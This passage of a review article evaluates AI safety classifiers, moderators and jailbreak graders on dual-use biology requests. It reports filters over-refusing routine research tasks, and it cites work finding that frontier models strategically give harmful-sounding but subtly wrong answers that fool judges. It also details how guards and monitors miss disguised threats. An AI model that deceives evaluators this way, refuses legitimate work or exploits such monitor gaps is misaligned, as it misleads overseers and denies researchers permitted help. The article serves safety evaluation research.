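All three graders nearly always marked down a response when its answer was removed, but two of them failed to mark down more than half of the responses in which a wrong answer replaced it. Mahato scored these swaps on whether the response "answers the question", which a wrong answer does in a sense, so the rubric may again explain part of the gap. Mahato also settled on the scoring method after seeing the results and bases no main claim on them. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if graders check whether an answer is present more reliably than whether it is correct.

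*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports a validation test on chemistry answers with inserted mistakes. Rubric grading caught about a tenth of the mistakes, while a comparison by a frontier model caught about half.

### Refusals that came before the moderator

Mahato's first four studies tested whether adding a moderator to a biology assistant makes it more selective. Selectivity is the share of dual-use requests on which the system intervenes (by warning, redacting or refusing) minus the share of matched benign requests on which it intervenes. A system that blocks everything or nothing scores zero.

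A request can stop at two points. The provider of the guarded model may refuse it, through the model itself or a filter on its input, and only the rest reach the added moderator. If $P$ is 1 when the provider refuses and $D$ is 1 when the moderator intervenes on a request that reached it, the final intervention is

$$I = P + (1 - P)\,D$$

so total selectivity splits exactly into a part due to the provider and a part that the moderator adds.

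In Study 2, Mahato paired each of two guarded models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each of three added moderators: a Claude model, a Gemini model and a rule that looks for certain words and formatting. Two of the six pairings met preset targets for selectivity and for leaving ordinary biology tasks alone. Both used Opus, and their selectivity was 51.1 and 55.3 points. Anyone looking only at the final results would have credited the Gemini moderator and the word rule.

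But the provider had refused all 47 dual-use requests and 21 of the 47 benign ones. Those refusals alone account for 55.3 points. The word rule added nothing, and the Gemini moderator subtracted 4.3 points because Mahato counted its malformed outputs against it. No dual-use request reached either moderator on this route, so the result doesn't measure how well they would have handled one. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nothing, so the moderators saw every request. They added 6.4 and 2.1 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

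Study 3 repeated the Opus pairings on 104 new pairs of requests. The provider refused 92 of the 104 requests labelled for refusal and 31 of the benign ones. Of the 12 requests labelled for refusal that the provider let through, the word rule stopped three and the Gemini moderator stopped none. Both systems intervened on far more than the permitted 20% of benign requests. A fourth study was meant to test another provider's model but never started because the model was no longer available.

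Adding a moderator sometimes makes a difference. In the exploratory first study, a Claude Haiku 4.5 moderator gave 59.6 points of selectivity on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 27.7 on o4-mini. Neither model had refused any of the matched requests, so the moderator received the dual-use ones and separated many of them from the benign ones. The effect sizes are uncertain because Mahato chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and the o4-mini figure had been 57.4 before a stricter threshold rule. Even so, a moderator needs to be tested on requests that reach it, which is difficult when the guarded model refuses most of them.

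### Judges that reward a convincing answer

A separate line of work grades the answers that models give to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's rules. Early studies often counted any answer without a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that many such answers were vague or incoherent and would help nobody. Their grader, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether the answer is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

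$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Across 1,361 answers rated by five hired labellers, StrongREJECT's scores differed from the labellers' ratings by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.580 for a search for refusal phrases. A version built on Gemma 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, did almost as well after training on about 15,000 of the larger grader's scores.

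However, the formula has no term for truth, so a detailed, confident and completely wrong answer can get full marks. Training a small model on these scores gives it no signal to mark such answers down. Souly and colleagues also chose questions that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made grading easier but excluded the expert material where convincing errors are hardest to spot.

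In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 154 intentionally wrong answers to harmful requests. The models that wrote them had been offered a choice of how to respond and had chosen to appear to comply while inserting errors. A judge that calls such an answer a successful jailbreak has missed the errors.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether judges were sensitive to the order of steps. They took 137 harmless procedures from wikiHow and rearranged the steps either into another workable order or into one that broke a dependency, such as using a part before making it. All judges ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. JADES splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. SEAV is Wu and colleagues' own method.

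| Judge | Deliberately wrong answers accepted | Verdicts changed by a broken order | Verdicts changed by another workable order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 57.8% | 71.9% | 26.6% |
| Single prompt with web search | 57.1% | 81.7% | 13.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 15.8% | 10.5% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 61.0% | 9.6% |

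StrongREJECT accepted nearly all of the deliberately wrong answers and almost never reacted to an impossible order, yet it agrees very well with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. StrongREJECT matched the labels 89.5% and 93.0% of the time, second only to JADES. Wu and colleagues found 92.0% agreement on a similar set.

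Both results can be right if the human labels don't measure correctness either. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) write in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that an annotator who can program can tell whether a code snippet would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible. The paper's own guideline counted steps for weapons or hacking as a success even if the steps wouldn't work. That rule is sensible for finding policy violations, but matching such labels doesn't show that a judge can spot errors.

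Judges also disagree most often on harmful answers. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on 1,040 answers, most of them refusals. A human annotator had labelled 48 of the answers as harmful. The judges split on 112 answers, including 39 of the 48 harmful ones.

Nobody confirmed that each of the 154 answers meant to be wrong was actually wrong. A model trying to sabotage an answer might do it badly or leave useful parts intact, so some of the acceptances may be correct. Comparisons between judges are more reliable than the absolute rates because all the judges graded the same answers.

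### Looking up the claims

One remedy is to give the grader web access, as OpenAI did for the factuality grader it used on GPT-5. Humans agreed with that grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to identify more factual errors correctly than the humans did. If so, the grader's accuracy is higher than 75%.

That reading is plausible, since people checking claims by hand get tired and may not know where to look. But OpenAI doesn't say how many disagreements its staff inspected or how often they sided with the grader. Errors that both the grader and the human missed would count as agreement. The humans also judged only claims the grader had extracted, so the figure doesn't cover any it failed to extract. And the prompts represented ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where a search is more likely to find the answer than it is for a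 specialist laboratory problem.

Web access by itself made little difference in Wu and colleagues' test. It lowered the single-prompt judge's acceptance of wrong answers by less than one percentage point, and fact-checking made JADES slightly worse. SEAV does better by splitting the answer into steps, searching for evidence on each one, identifying how the steps depend on each other, and only then scoring whether someone could follow the procedure. It still accepted 42.2% of the wrong answers with Gemini 3 Flash as its judge, compared with 18.2% with GLM-5, so the choice of judge model also matters a great deal.

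Wu and colleagues consider SEAV the best balanced of the judges on ordering. The single prompt with web search caught more of the broken orders but had slightly more false reactions. It also had far fewer procedures to judge, because it had accepted only 60 of the 137 originals, while SEAV had accepted 136.

Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 22% to 51% of the sampled answers from three of the benchmarks and none from the fourth. No expert checked whether SEAV or the benchmark labels were right. If SEAV is even roughly correct, many "harmful" examples used to score judges and guards contain instructions that wouldn't work.

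Checking what an answer says also doesn't reveal what it leaves out. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues found that SEAV could pass underspecified instructions such as "tighten until secure". SEAV also makes about eight model calls and five searches per answer, which cost about 20 cents and take about half a minute, while a live guard may have only a tenth of a second. Wu and colleagues suggest using a cheaper judge first and reserving SEAV for doubtful cases, but they haven't tested how much this saves, and the cheaper judge may not flag a fluent mistake as doubtful.

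### Why detail passes for correctness

Length, numbers, ordered steps and technical terms are fair evidence that an answer is actionable, because people need detail to carry it out. These features are also easy to detect, but they stay the same when the answer is wrong. A grader needs to know about baking to tell a recipe at 60 °C from one at 180 °C, because the two have the same length, layout and vocabulary. A grader that relies on those features must give both the same score.

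Training does little to supply that knowledge. A training set might contain 1,000 detailed answers, of which 900 would work. If the labellers mark all 1,000 as harmful without testing the instructions, a classifier that flags every detailed answer matches every label. Even with perfect labels, it would be right on 90% of them, and learning to find the other 100 would require expertise in every field covered. Flagging every detailed answer is much easier to learn, but it fails without warning when the guarded model starts to produce detailed answers that are mostly wrong.

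Mahato's word rule shows the shortcut in an extreme form because Mahato wrote it by hand. The rule adds points for numbered structure, exactness, sourcing, troubleshooting and dense numbers. Switching off the detection of numbered steps changed 37.3% of its decisions, more than switching off any other answer feature. A version that looked only at the answer intervened on 97.7% of legitimate biology questions. Among matched requests, it intervened more often on the benign ones than on the dual-use ones. Learned classifiers are subtler, but any detector of numbered steps will flag a good biology answer, whatever the answer's purpose.

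Vocabulary can mislead in the same way. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 answers from one model that the human annotator considered harmless. Thirty-two of these appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier was given only the answers, without the requests, and the refusals mentioned the weapon.

Direct evidence on small guards comes from emptier answers than those with hidden mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested whether guards rank genuinely harmful answers above useless ones, such as a promise of a step-by-step guide with nothing after it. A guard that gave every answer the same score would get 0.5. Llama Guard 4 got 0.33, WildGuard 0.29 and ShieldGemma 0.10, though ShieldGemma separated harmful answers from refusals perfectly. The test is strict, because the lowest-scoring of four harmful answers has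 to score higher than the useless one. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers hadn't trained many of these classifiers to consider relevance or usefulness.

Counting how many words an answer shares with a harmful reference answer scored 0.98. A live guard has no reference answer, and a wrong temperature would barely change the word overlap, but the result shows that spotting an empty promise takes little understanding. Mahato also tried a very small classifier, IBM's 38-million-parameter Granite Guardian HAP, which showed no selectivity between dual-use and benign biology. It was built to detect toxic language, and it could read only the first 512 tokens, so most of the answers were cut short.

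None of these tests gave a small moderation model a detailed answer with one wrong step. Mahato and Wu and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models notice errors, and those models were larger than most moderation models and had more time to respond. Smaller classifiers trained on policy labels seem unlikely to do better, but none of these studies measured this.

Wu and colleagues' deliberately wrong answers were also unusually detailed. A language model judged that 85.7% of them contained enough specifics, compared with 44.6% of the answers in their human-labelled set. Judges that reward detail would do worst on such a set. This helps explain StrongREJECT's 95.5% and suggests the rate would be lower for wrong answers of ordinary length and detail.

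Models can also produce wrong answers of this type on their own. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly incorrect, even when they have other options, and that more capable models do this better. A judge reading the text may then record a useless answer as dangerous. The same paper finds that activation probes can detect this behaviour from the model's internal signals. These probes detect deliberate dishonesty, so they may not help with the guarded model's unintentional mistakes.

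## Open moderation models tested on expert-written biology tasks

Outsiders can test open moderation models directly because developers publish the models. Biologists have recently written tasks to test them, including legitimate requests that look alarming and dangerous ones that look ordinary. Most of these tests give the moderation model only a request. A few also include an answer, but no published account describes anyone checking whether the answer would work.

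### Alarming words and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 107 biology tasks written by 14 specialists. Sixty-one are routine tasks adapted from published research, and many contain words such as "toxin" or "pathogen". In one, the user requests small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom researcher might. The other 46 are red-team tasks, fictional requests meant to test a safeguard. They read like ordinary laboratory work, and only someone who analyses the attached data would see the hazard.

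The team tested AI systems that each combined a model, its provider's filters and the software that lets the model use files and tools. Across 16 combinations, with three runs per task, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of red-team tasks, which were constructed threats. Nearly every system refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model could examine the data. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter stopped 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

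Systems that refused more red-team tasks also refused more legitimate routine tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a stricter filter would refuse more of everything even if it could tell the two kinds of task apart. The higher refusal rate for routine tasks is better evidence. But the specialists kept obvious warning words out of the red-team tasks, while the routine tasks often contained them, so a filter that reacts to words was likely to do worse than chance. The benchmark reveals this weakness but doesn't measure how often it matters in ordinary use.

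Wintermute and colleagues treat the refusal rate as a measure of strictness, which each developer may set differently, and don't count every routine refusal as an error either.

GPT-5.5 and Grok did slightly better when the researchers asked them to reason about the risk and decide whether each task was acceptable. They correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when asked to carry out the tasks. Filters still blocked many requests, so few cases tested the models' own judgement.

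### Six open guards on 73 of the tasks

Open guard models can be tested on their own, unlike the filters inside closed systems. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* presented one on 4 August 2026, a classifier that takes its policy in plain language. A few days later LatchBio, a company that helped write the benchmark, tested Shieldstral and five other open guards. Its report, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, covers 33 red-team tasks and 40 routine ones.

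Guards can't open files, so LatchBio pasted the data into each request. LatchBio ran every guard on every task three times and used the majority verdict. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard accept a written policy, so LatchBio gave them one about meaningful uplift toward biological weapons. The other four applied their built-in categories.

| Guard | Red-team tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
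|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | more than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Qwen3Guard flagged 14 of the 40 routine tasks and WildGuard flagged 11.

Of the four guards in the table, only Llama Guard 4 flagged threats more often than legitimate work. It also had the highest overall accuracy, at 58%, but a guard that never flagged anything would get all 40 routine tasks right and score 55%. With so few tasks, a rough 95% interval for the 21-point gap between Llama Guard 4's two flag rates runs from about 0 to 42 points, so the gap could be mostly luck. LatchBio's overall score of roughly 28% for Nemotron looks like a mistake, since the two rates it reports for that guard imply about 52%.

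Shieldstral gives each request a score between 0 and 1 and leaves the user to choose the cutoff. LatchBio therefore also measured how well it ranks requests, using the area under the curve, or AUC. This compares every threat with every benign task and asks which one the guard scored as riskier:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs where the threat scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{all pairs of one threat and one benign task}}$$

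A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. The 33 threats and 40 benign tasks form 1,320 pairs of one threat and one benign task. Shieldstral's AUC of 0.41 means the threat scored higher in only about 540 of them. Its average score was 0.005 for threats and 0.072 for benign tasks.

LatchBio describes this ranking as backwards, but a rough 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.28 to 0.54, so Shieldstral's ranking may have been random. Either way, no cutoff got more than 40 of the 73 tasks right, which a guard could match by letting everything through.

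A developer choosing between Shieldstral and Llama Guard 4 by their scores on general safety benchmarks would have picked Shieldstral, which did much worse on biology. Mistral's documentation for the model, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, reports an F1 of 88.1% for Shieldstral and 74.3% for Llama Guard 4 on the requests in WildGuardTest, a widely used test. On ToxicChat, which consists of user requests to a chatbot, the figures are 84.1% and 51.0%.

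### What the guards reacted to

The routine tasks that guards refused most often nearly all named a disease. Five of the six guards refused each of these:

- a toolkit for engineering the *Salmonella* genome
- a gene drive against malaria, meaning a genetic change designed to spread through a wild mosquito population
- a piece of DNA for a mouse model of multiple sclerosis
- a study of how a virus that causes meningitis binds to cells

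Four of the six also refused work on an Ebola diagnostic test. LatchBio suspects that the guards associate these names with outbreaks because the two appear together in their training text. The multiple sclerosis case fits this explanation well, because the disease isn't infectious. The gene drive case is less clear, because the technology is controversial whatever disease it targets. LatchBio doesn't report running the same request with the disease name changed, which would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the work.

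The guards also assigned strange categories. Qwen3Guard classified the malaria gene drive as sexual content and an analysis of the relationships among flu strains as a jailbreak. Llama Guard 4 put the Ebola diagnostic under "Code Interpreter Abuse", a category for misuse of a tool that runs programs.

These labels matter most for Llama Guard 4, because they cast doubt on its 76% result. Counting repeated runs, it applied its indiscriminate weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to red-team tasks. It flagged the real threats mainly as code abuse, apparently because the requests contained scripts or sequence files. An operator who acted only on the weapons category would have blocked vaccine work and let almost every threat through. The verdicts alone don't show this problem, because a correct flag counts the same whatever caused it.

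Gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, so LatchBio could see where it went wrong. It used the term "dual-use" in 68% to 81% of trials and cited the policy in 72% to 82%, which suggests its reasoning addressed the right question. Yet in 84% of red-team trials it reasoned its way to a verdict of harmless. In one of them, it called the request normal, educational and legitimate without examining the data that would have shown otherwise.

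The guard made the opposite error on the malaria gene drive. It classified the work as defensive but still flagged it as a violation, on the grounds that a specific engineering design would give meaningful uplift. That reading is defensible, because LatchBio's policy exempts defensive biology only if it provides no such uplift. Some of the false alarms may therefore come from the policy rather than the guard.

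The guard tended to write more when it flagged a task, whether or not the flag was correct. Its median reasoning length on red-team tasks was 343 words when it flagged them and 141 when it didn't. On routine tasks, where flags were wrong, the medians were 321 and 202. LatchBio also suggests, from the red-team figures, that longer reasoning helps to uncover hidden threats, but the link between length and flagging is a simpler explanation for both sets of figures.

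When given long stretches of genetic sequence, WildGuard sometimes gave no verdict and instead repeated the same phrase or generated made-up sequence. Operators would need to decide in advance how to handle a request when the guard returns no usable verdict.

The title of LatchBio's post is stronger than the test can support. Wintermute and colleagues designed the red-team tasks for AI agents that can run software on a file, whereas a guard only reads the file once as plain text. A biologist judging the same raw sequence by eye would probably miss a lot too. Most of the guards also weren't trained for this job. According to LatchBio, only Llama Guard 4 explicitly lists biological weapons among its categories, and Mistral warns that Shieldstral is less reliable on very long documents and in fields its training data covers unevenly.

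The sample is also small, so each red-team task accounts for three percentage points. Marshall and colleagues make the same criticism of biosecurity benchmarks in general. LatchBio selected the tasks from a benchmark it helped write, and access to the full set is restricted, with only two example tasks public. Most importantly, the guards were tested only on requests. Their failures show that they react to the wrong features of a request, but the test did not measure whether they can judge if a response is accurate or usable.

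### Near-perfect scores on a narrower job

A small classifier can do far better when trained for one kind of request. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, built BioSafe-Guard to recognize requests to design toxic proteins. The 340-million-parameter model starts from an encoder pretrained on biomedical papers. The team trained it on 300 toxic-protein requests and 300 harmless protein-design requests.

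They first assessed it by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the examples, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every example had been used for testing. The average F1 was 0.992. The final version then caught 624 of 631 new toxin requests (99%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 harmless ones (1%). Llama Guard 3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, caught about 84% of the toxin requests and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

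The second test was easier than it sounds because Quan and colleagues had vetted the harmless requests to make sure that none mentioned toxins, virulence factors or pathogens. Vocabulary alone could therefore separate the harmless requests from the harmful ones almost completely. The test included no legitimate requests full of alarming words, such as a malaria researcher might write.

BioSafe-Guard's mistakes also suggest that it relies on vocabulary. The seven requests it missed lacked explicit threat terms and concerned proteins that researchers also study for ordinary purposes. The three false alarms showed the opposite pattern. One involved a protein from tick saliva that is useful in research on preventing blood clots. Quan and colleagues conclude that any classifier that uses only the text of a request will have this limitation.

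BioSafe-Guard had learned more than a list of forbidden words. A general-purpose encoder of the same size, trained on the same examples, did nearly as well on the main test, catching 97.5% of toxin requests and flagging 0.7% of harmless ones. The researchers then used each classifier to screen questions for a large model taking a biology exam. The model scored 94.0% with no filter, 93.2% with BioSafe-Guard, and 55.5% with the general-purpose encoder, which blocked many ordinary biology questions. Biomedical training evidently helped BioSafe-Guard distinguish toxin design from the rest of biology, an ability the main test had barely measured.

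BioSafe-Guard still detects a type of request, but the uplift from a request depends on which model answers it. Quan and colleagues showed this by using specialised software to estimate whether each answer from 32 guarded models contained a plausible protein and whether that protein was likely to be toxic. Ten of the models refused nothing, yet the share of their answers that passed every check ranged from 0% to 24.4%. BioSafe-Guard blocks the same 624 requests for all of them, including requests that would have produced only gibberish.

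The team also tested whether language models could replace the software by reading the answers. Five models judged 631 answers from one guarded model, 320 of which had passed every check. Asked whether each answer was a genuine biosecurity threat, four of the judges identified at most 4 of the 320. The best identified 56 and raised 49 false alarms. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so the software's verdicts are predictions and some may be wrong. Even so, every judge disagreed with the software on most of the 320, despite being much larger than any guard in LatchBio's test.

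This is the closest that published work on biology guards comes to checking whether an answer has real content. Quan and colleagues think it takes too much computation to run in real time, which is one reason they filtered requests instead.

### Expert labels on documents

Filters for training data have more expert-selected examples. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that tries to keep a language model from learning dual-use biology by removing documents before training. The filter checks every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. In the two-stage version, which is a cascade like those that screen chat traffic, any document with at least two of the terms goes to a small encoder that determines whether to remove it.

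The expert labels record which collection each paper came from. The positive examples are papers that specialists had used to write a public multiple-choice test on dual-use biology. The negative examples are general biology papers, chosen after using keywords to exclude sensitive topics. The labels therefore don't show whether a paper's methods work or would help anyone cause harm. The keyword exclusion also gives the filter the same advantage that BioSafe-Guard had.

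The term list alone caught 98% of the positive documents in a test set, with a precision of 58%. When the test also included web pages labelled by a language model, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%. Most of the harmful-looking documents were therefore easy to find by their vocabulary, but it was hard to avoid flagging the others.

Filtering achieved its aim. A model trained on unfiltered data scored 43% on a version of the multiple-choice test from which the team had removed easily guessed questions. The filtered models scored 34% to 37%, where guessing would give 25%, and lost almost no general knowledge. Topic recognition is good enough for filtering because discarding a harmless paper matters little when hundreds of millions of documents remain. But a guard model with 44% precision would be wrong about more than half of the people it stopped.

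### Shortcuts that only an audit revealed

Constitutional BioGuard is a family of small biology classifiers, each with 184 million parameters. Its developer, jang1563, reports in *Constitutional BioGuard v4* that version 3 flagged 94% of XSTest's safe requests, which resemble harmful ones. It caught only 2% of the harmful biology in another test. In a third test, it flagged every answer that complied with the user's request, whether or not the answer was harmful, apparently because it had learned to treat a helpful tone as a sign of danger.

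For version 4, jang1563 added training examples in which compliance and harm no longer went together. False alarms on XSTest fell to zero, and recall on harmful biology rose, but only to 32%. Version 5 fixed another false-alarm problem, but recall dropped to 17%, so jang1563 didn't release it.

An audit also invalidated one of version 4's best results. The false alarm rate on a set of health questions had appeared to fall from 98.5% to 1.22%, but jang1563 found that all of the test questions were also in the training data. A clean test on different questions gave 2.1%, close to the original figure, though nobody could have known that before running it.

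A later classifier in the same family reads the request and the answer together. *constitutional-bioguard-response* (jang1563) compares it with larger guard models on 554 biology answers, 343 of them labelled harmful.

| Guard | Parameters | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional BioGuard, response version | 0.18 billion | 92.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 93.3% | 14.2% |
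| WildGuard | 7 billion | 90.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 85.1% | 5.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 61.5% | 3.3% |

All of these guards look much more capable here than the open guards did in LatchBio's test. But the answers come from easier material, because jang1563 took the biology items from general safety datasets. Some of the competing guards may have trained on the same datasets, which would raise their scores. The labels mark whether an answer is harmful under a general policy, not whether its instructions work.

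The response version isn't really specific to biology either. It flagged 85.3% of harmful biology and 82.5% of other harmful content, and jang1563 warns that the "Bio" in its name reflects only the project's origin. It also had trouble with harmless answers dense with technical content. Extra training on such answers cut false alarms on similar ones from 28.8% to 1.6%, but the improvement didn't carry over to the 211 harmless biology answers in the main comparison, where the rate went from 18.5% to 19.4%.

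A companion classifier for requests had misleadingly high recall. It caught 98.3% of harmful requests at its normal cutoff, which jang1563 first took for success, but it was flagging requests almost indiscriminately. It later scored 0.121 on a measure that covers precision at every cutoff, against 0.605 for its larger teacher model. The documentation now recommends Qwen3Guard to anyone who needs a small guard for answers. These are one developer's own measurements, but few developers have an incentive to invent such unflattering results.

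### Grading severity

A guard that gives only a yes or no doesn't measure how much an answer would help. Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard, which has 8 billion parameters, to assign one of five severity levels as well. It reached an average F1 of 78.4% across the levels on their test of 988 answers, while GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 54.3% even with five worked examples in its instructions. A fairly small model can therefore learn to grade an answer's apparent severity, given enough labelled examples.

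Ordinary guards react to some of the same differences. Llama Guard 3 flagged 10% of answers at level 1, 46% at level 2, 77% at level 3 and 75% at level 4. The low rate at level 1 may be acceptable, because many policies would allow the educational discussion found there. It is more worrying that the guard was no better at catching the most severe answers, at level 4, than those at level 3.

Yin and colleagues also measured how well people agree about severity, which few others have done. On 200 answers, each labelled by at least three annotators, agreement beyond chance was 0.53, where 1 is perfect. Uplift in a specialist field is probably harder to agree on, because annotators must also know whether the instructions are right.

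Assigning BingoGuard's levels doesn't require that knowledge. The levels combine seven features, including whether the answer discusses or instructs, whether it endorses the harm, and how many people it could affect. Accuracy isn't one of the features, and StrongREJECT's formula also has no term for truth.

### Specialised guards against general-purpose models

If small guards lack understanding, a large general-purpose model might be a better monitor. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reported that general-purpose models, given only a one-line instruction to classify a request as harmful or benign, clearly outperformed commercial and open guards on its benchmark, BELLS. Two of the specialised guards, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, flagged none of the plainly worded requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

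That zero is weaker evidence against the two products than it looks, because both target jailbreaks and a plain question isn't one. But *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* also found that some guards flagged anything written in the form of a jailbreak, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, and this opposite error suggests the same shallow recognition. Among the general-purpose models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted its own classification on about 30% of prompts, for example by answering a question it had labelled harmful, which suggests that recognizing harm as a monitor and refusing it as an assistant are separate skills.

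The tests date from January and February 2025, and later results only partly support the finding. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised guards matched the best general-purpose models at content moderation. Both detected 93% to 96% of harmful items, and the typical guard was about five times as fast. General-purpose models were still better at detecting jailbreaks on three of four datasets. Neither benchmark includes Anthropic's classifiers, which outsiders can't test separately.

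Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, so their results include little dual-use biology of the kind in BioSecBench-Refusal. For their test of output classifiers, one language model wrote all 1,300 answers and another paraphrased them. The paraphrasing occasionally changed the exact meaning. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of the harmful answers for coherence, category and explicit harmful content, but nobody checked whether the harmful claims were true. They say that this was outside their expertise, and that the task of such systems is to "classify harmful intent and content type, not to audit factual accuracy".

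## What AI developers report about their biology and chemistry classifiers

The classifiers that protect the most capable models run only inside the companies that built them. Most public evidence about their accuracy therefore comes from the developers' own research papers and from system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models.

### OpenAI's two tiers

In August 2025, OpenAI published accuracy figures for both tiers of the biology filter on GPT-5's reasoning models. The first tier is a fast topic classifier, and the second is a reasoning model that sorts the content the first tier flags into a taxonomy of biological threats. The system checks user messages, GPT-5's tool calls, and its final answer.

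The taxonomy has three main categories. "Weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" covers meaningful uplift in work on self-replicating biological agents, even if the user is developing a vaccine. "Low-risk dual use" covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable laboratory or computational work. Two answers about the same organism can therefore fall in different categories if one gives more practical help.

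The fast tier judges only the topic, and the second tier judges uplift. The second tier is probably not a tiny model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the current version as a specially trained reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, whose smaller version has 21 billion parameters. gpt-oss-safeguard did poorly in LatchBio's test, but OpenAI's internal model has its own training and policy, so it may do much better.

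OpenAI tested the tiers separately. The last three rows below convert its percentages into counts.

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it had to identify | Biology conversations | Uplifting dual-use or weaponization content |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| Correct flags per 1,000 | 737 | 647 |
| False alarms per 1,000 flags | 263 | 353 |
| Misses for every 1,000 flags | about 31 | about 125 |

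Each of the second tier's 353 false alarms can block an answer that OpenAI's own policy allows, so they matter more than the first tier's 263, which only send non-biology conversations to the second tier.

OpenAI built the reasoning monitor's test from difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and ones on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic. A monitor should score worse on such a set than on everyday questions. But dangerous answers are much rarer in everyday use, which lowers precision there.

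The figures also leave the false-alarm rate unknown, because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless cases in the test. If $h$ is the harmful share, $r$ the recall and $P$ the precision, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flagged is

$$f = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{r\,(1-P)}{P} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times 0.457$$

OpenAI didn't publish what share of the test cases were harmful, so it's unclear what percentage of the harmless ones the monitor flagged. The figure would be about 46% if half the cases were harmful, and about 11% if a fifth were. The difference would matter a great deal to a biologist with a borderline question.

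OpenAI also didn't rerun the test for GPT-5. It reused the monitors from ChatGPT agent, released a month earlier, and reprinted their results. This is reasonable if GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent write similar answers, but a more capable model may give kinds of help that the old test didn't include.

The monitor did much better on a different sample. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts to get bioweapons content from GPT-5 and submitted 277 successful reports. OpenAI sorted these reports into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were the rubric errors already described, so its recall on real violations was 100%, compared with 83.8% on the difficult set. However, examples within a group resemble one another, so these 58 are weaker evidence than 58 unrelated cases would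 be.

### Why the two recalls can't be multiplied

Multiplying 0.960 by 0.838 gives 0.804, which suggests that the whole system catches about 80% of dangerous content. The correct calculation has the same form but needs different numbers:

$$\text{system recall} = \Pr(\text{tier 1 flags} \mid \text{dangerous}) \times \Pr(\text{tier 2 flags} \mid \text{dangerous and tier 1 flagged})$$

The published 96.0% is the share of all biology conversations that the first-tier topic classifier flags, and most of those conversations are harmless. Suppose a service has 100,000 biology conversations, of which 100 contain dangerous help. The classifier misses 4,000 conversations, which could include all of the dangerous ones or none of them, so its recall on dangerous content could be anything from 0% to 100%.

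It is probably above 96%, since detailed help with a biology experiment is full of biology terms. But users who try to hide their subject would lower it.

The second number, 83.8%, has a similar problem because OpenAI measured it on examples chosen for their difficulty, rather than on the dangerous conversations that the first tier passes along. The system also checks several points in each exchange, so a request that gets through may still lead to an answer that the monitor blocks. Only a test of the complete system can measure its recall, and OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 the following year.

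### Anthropic's written rules

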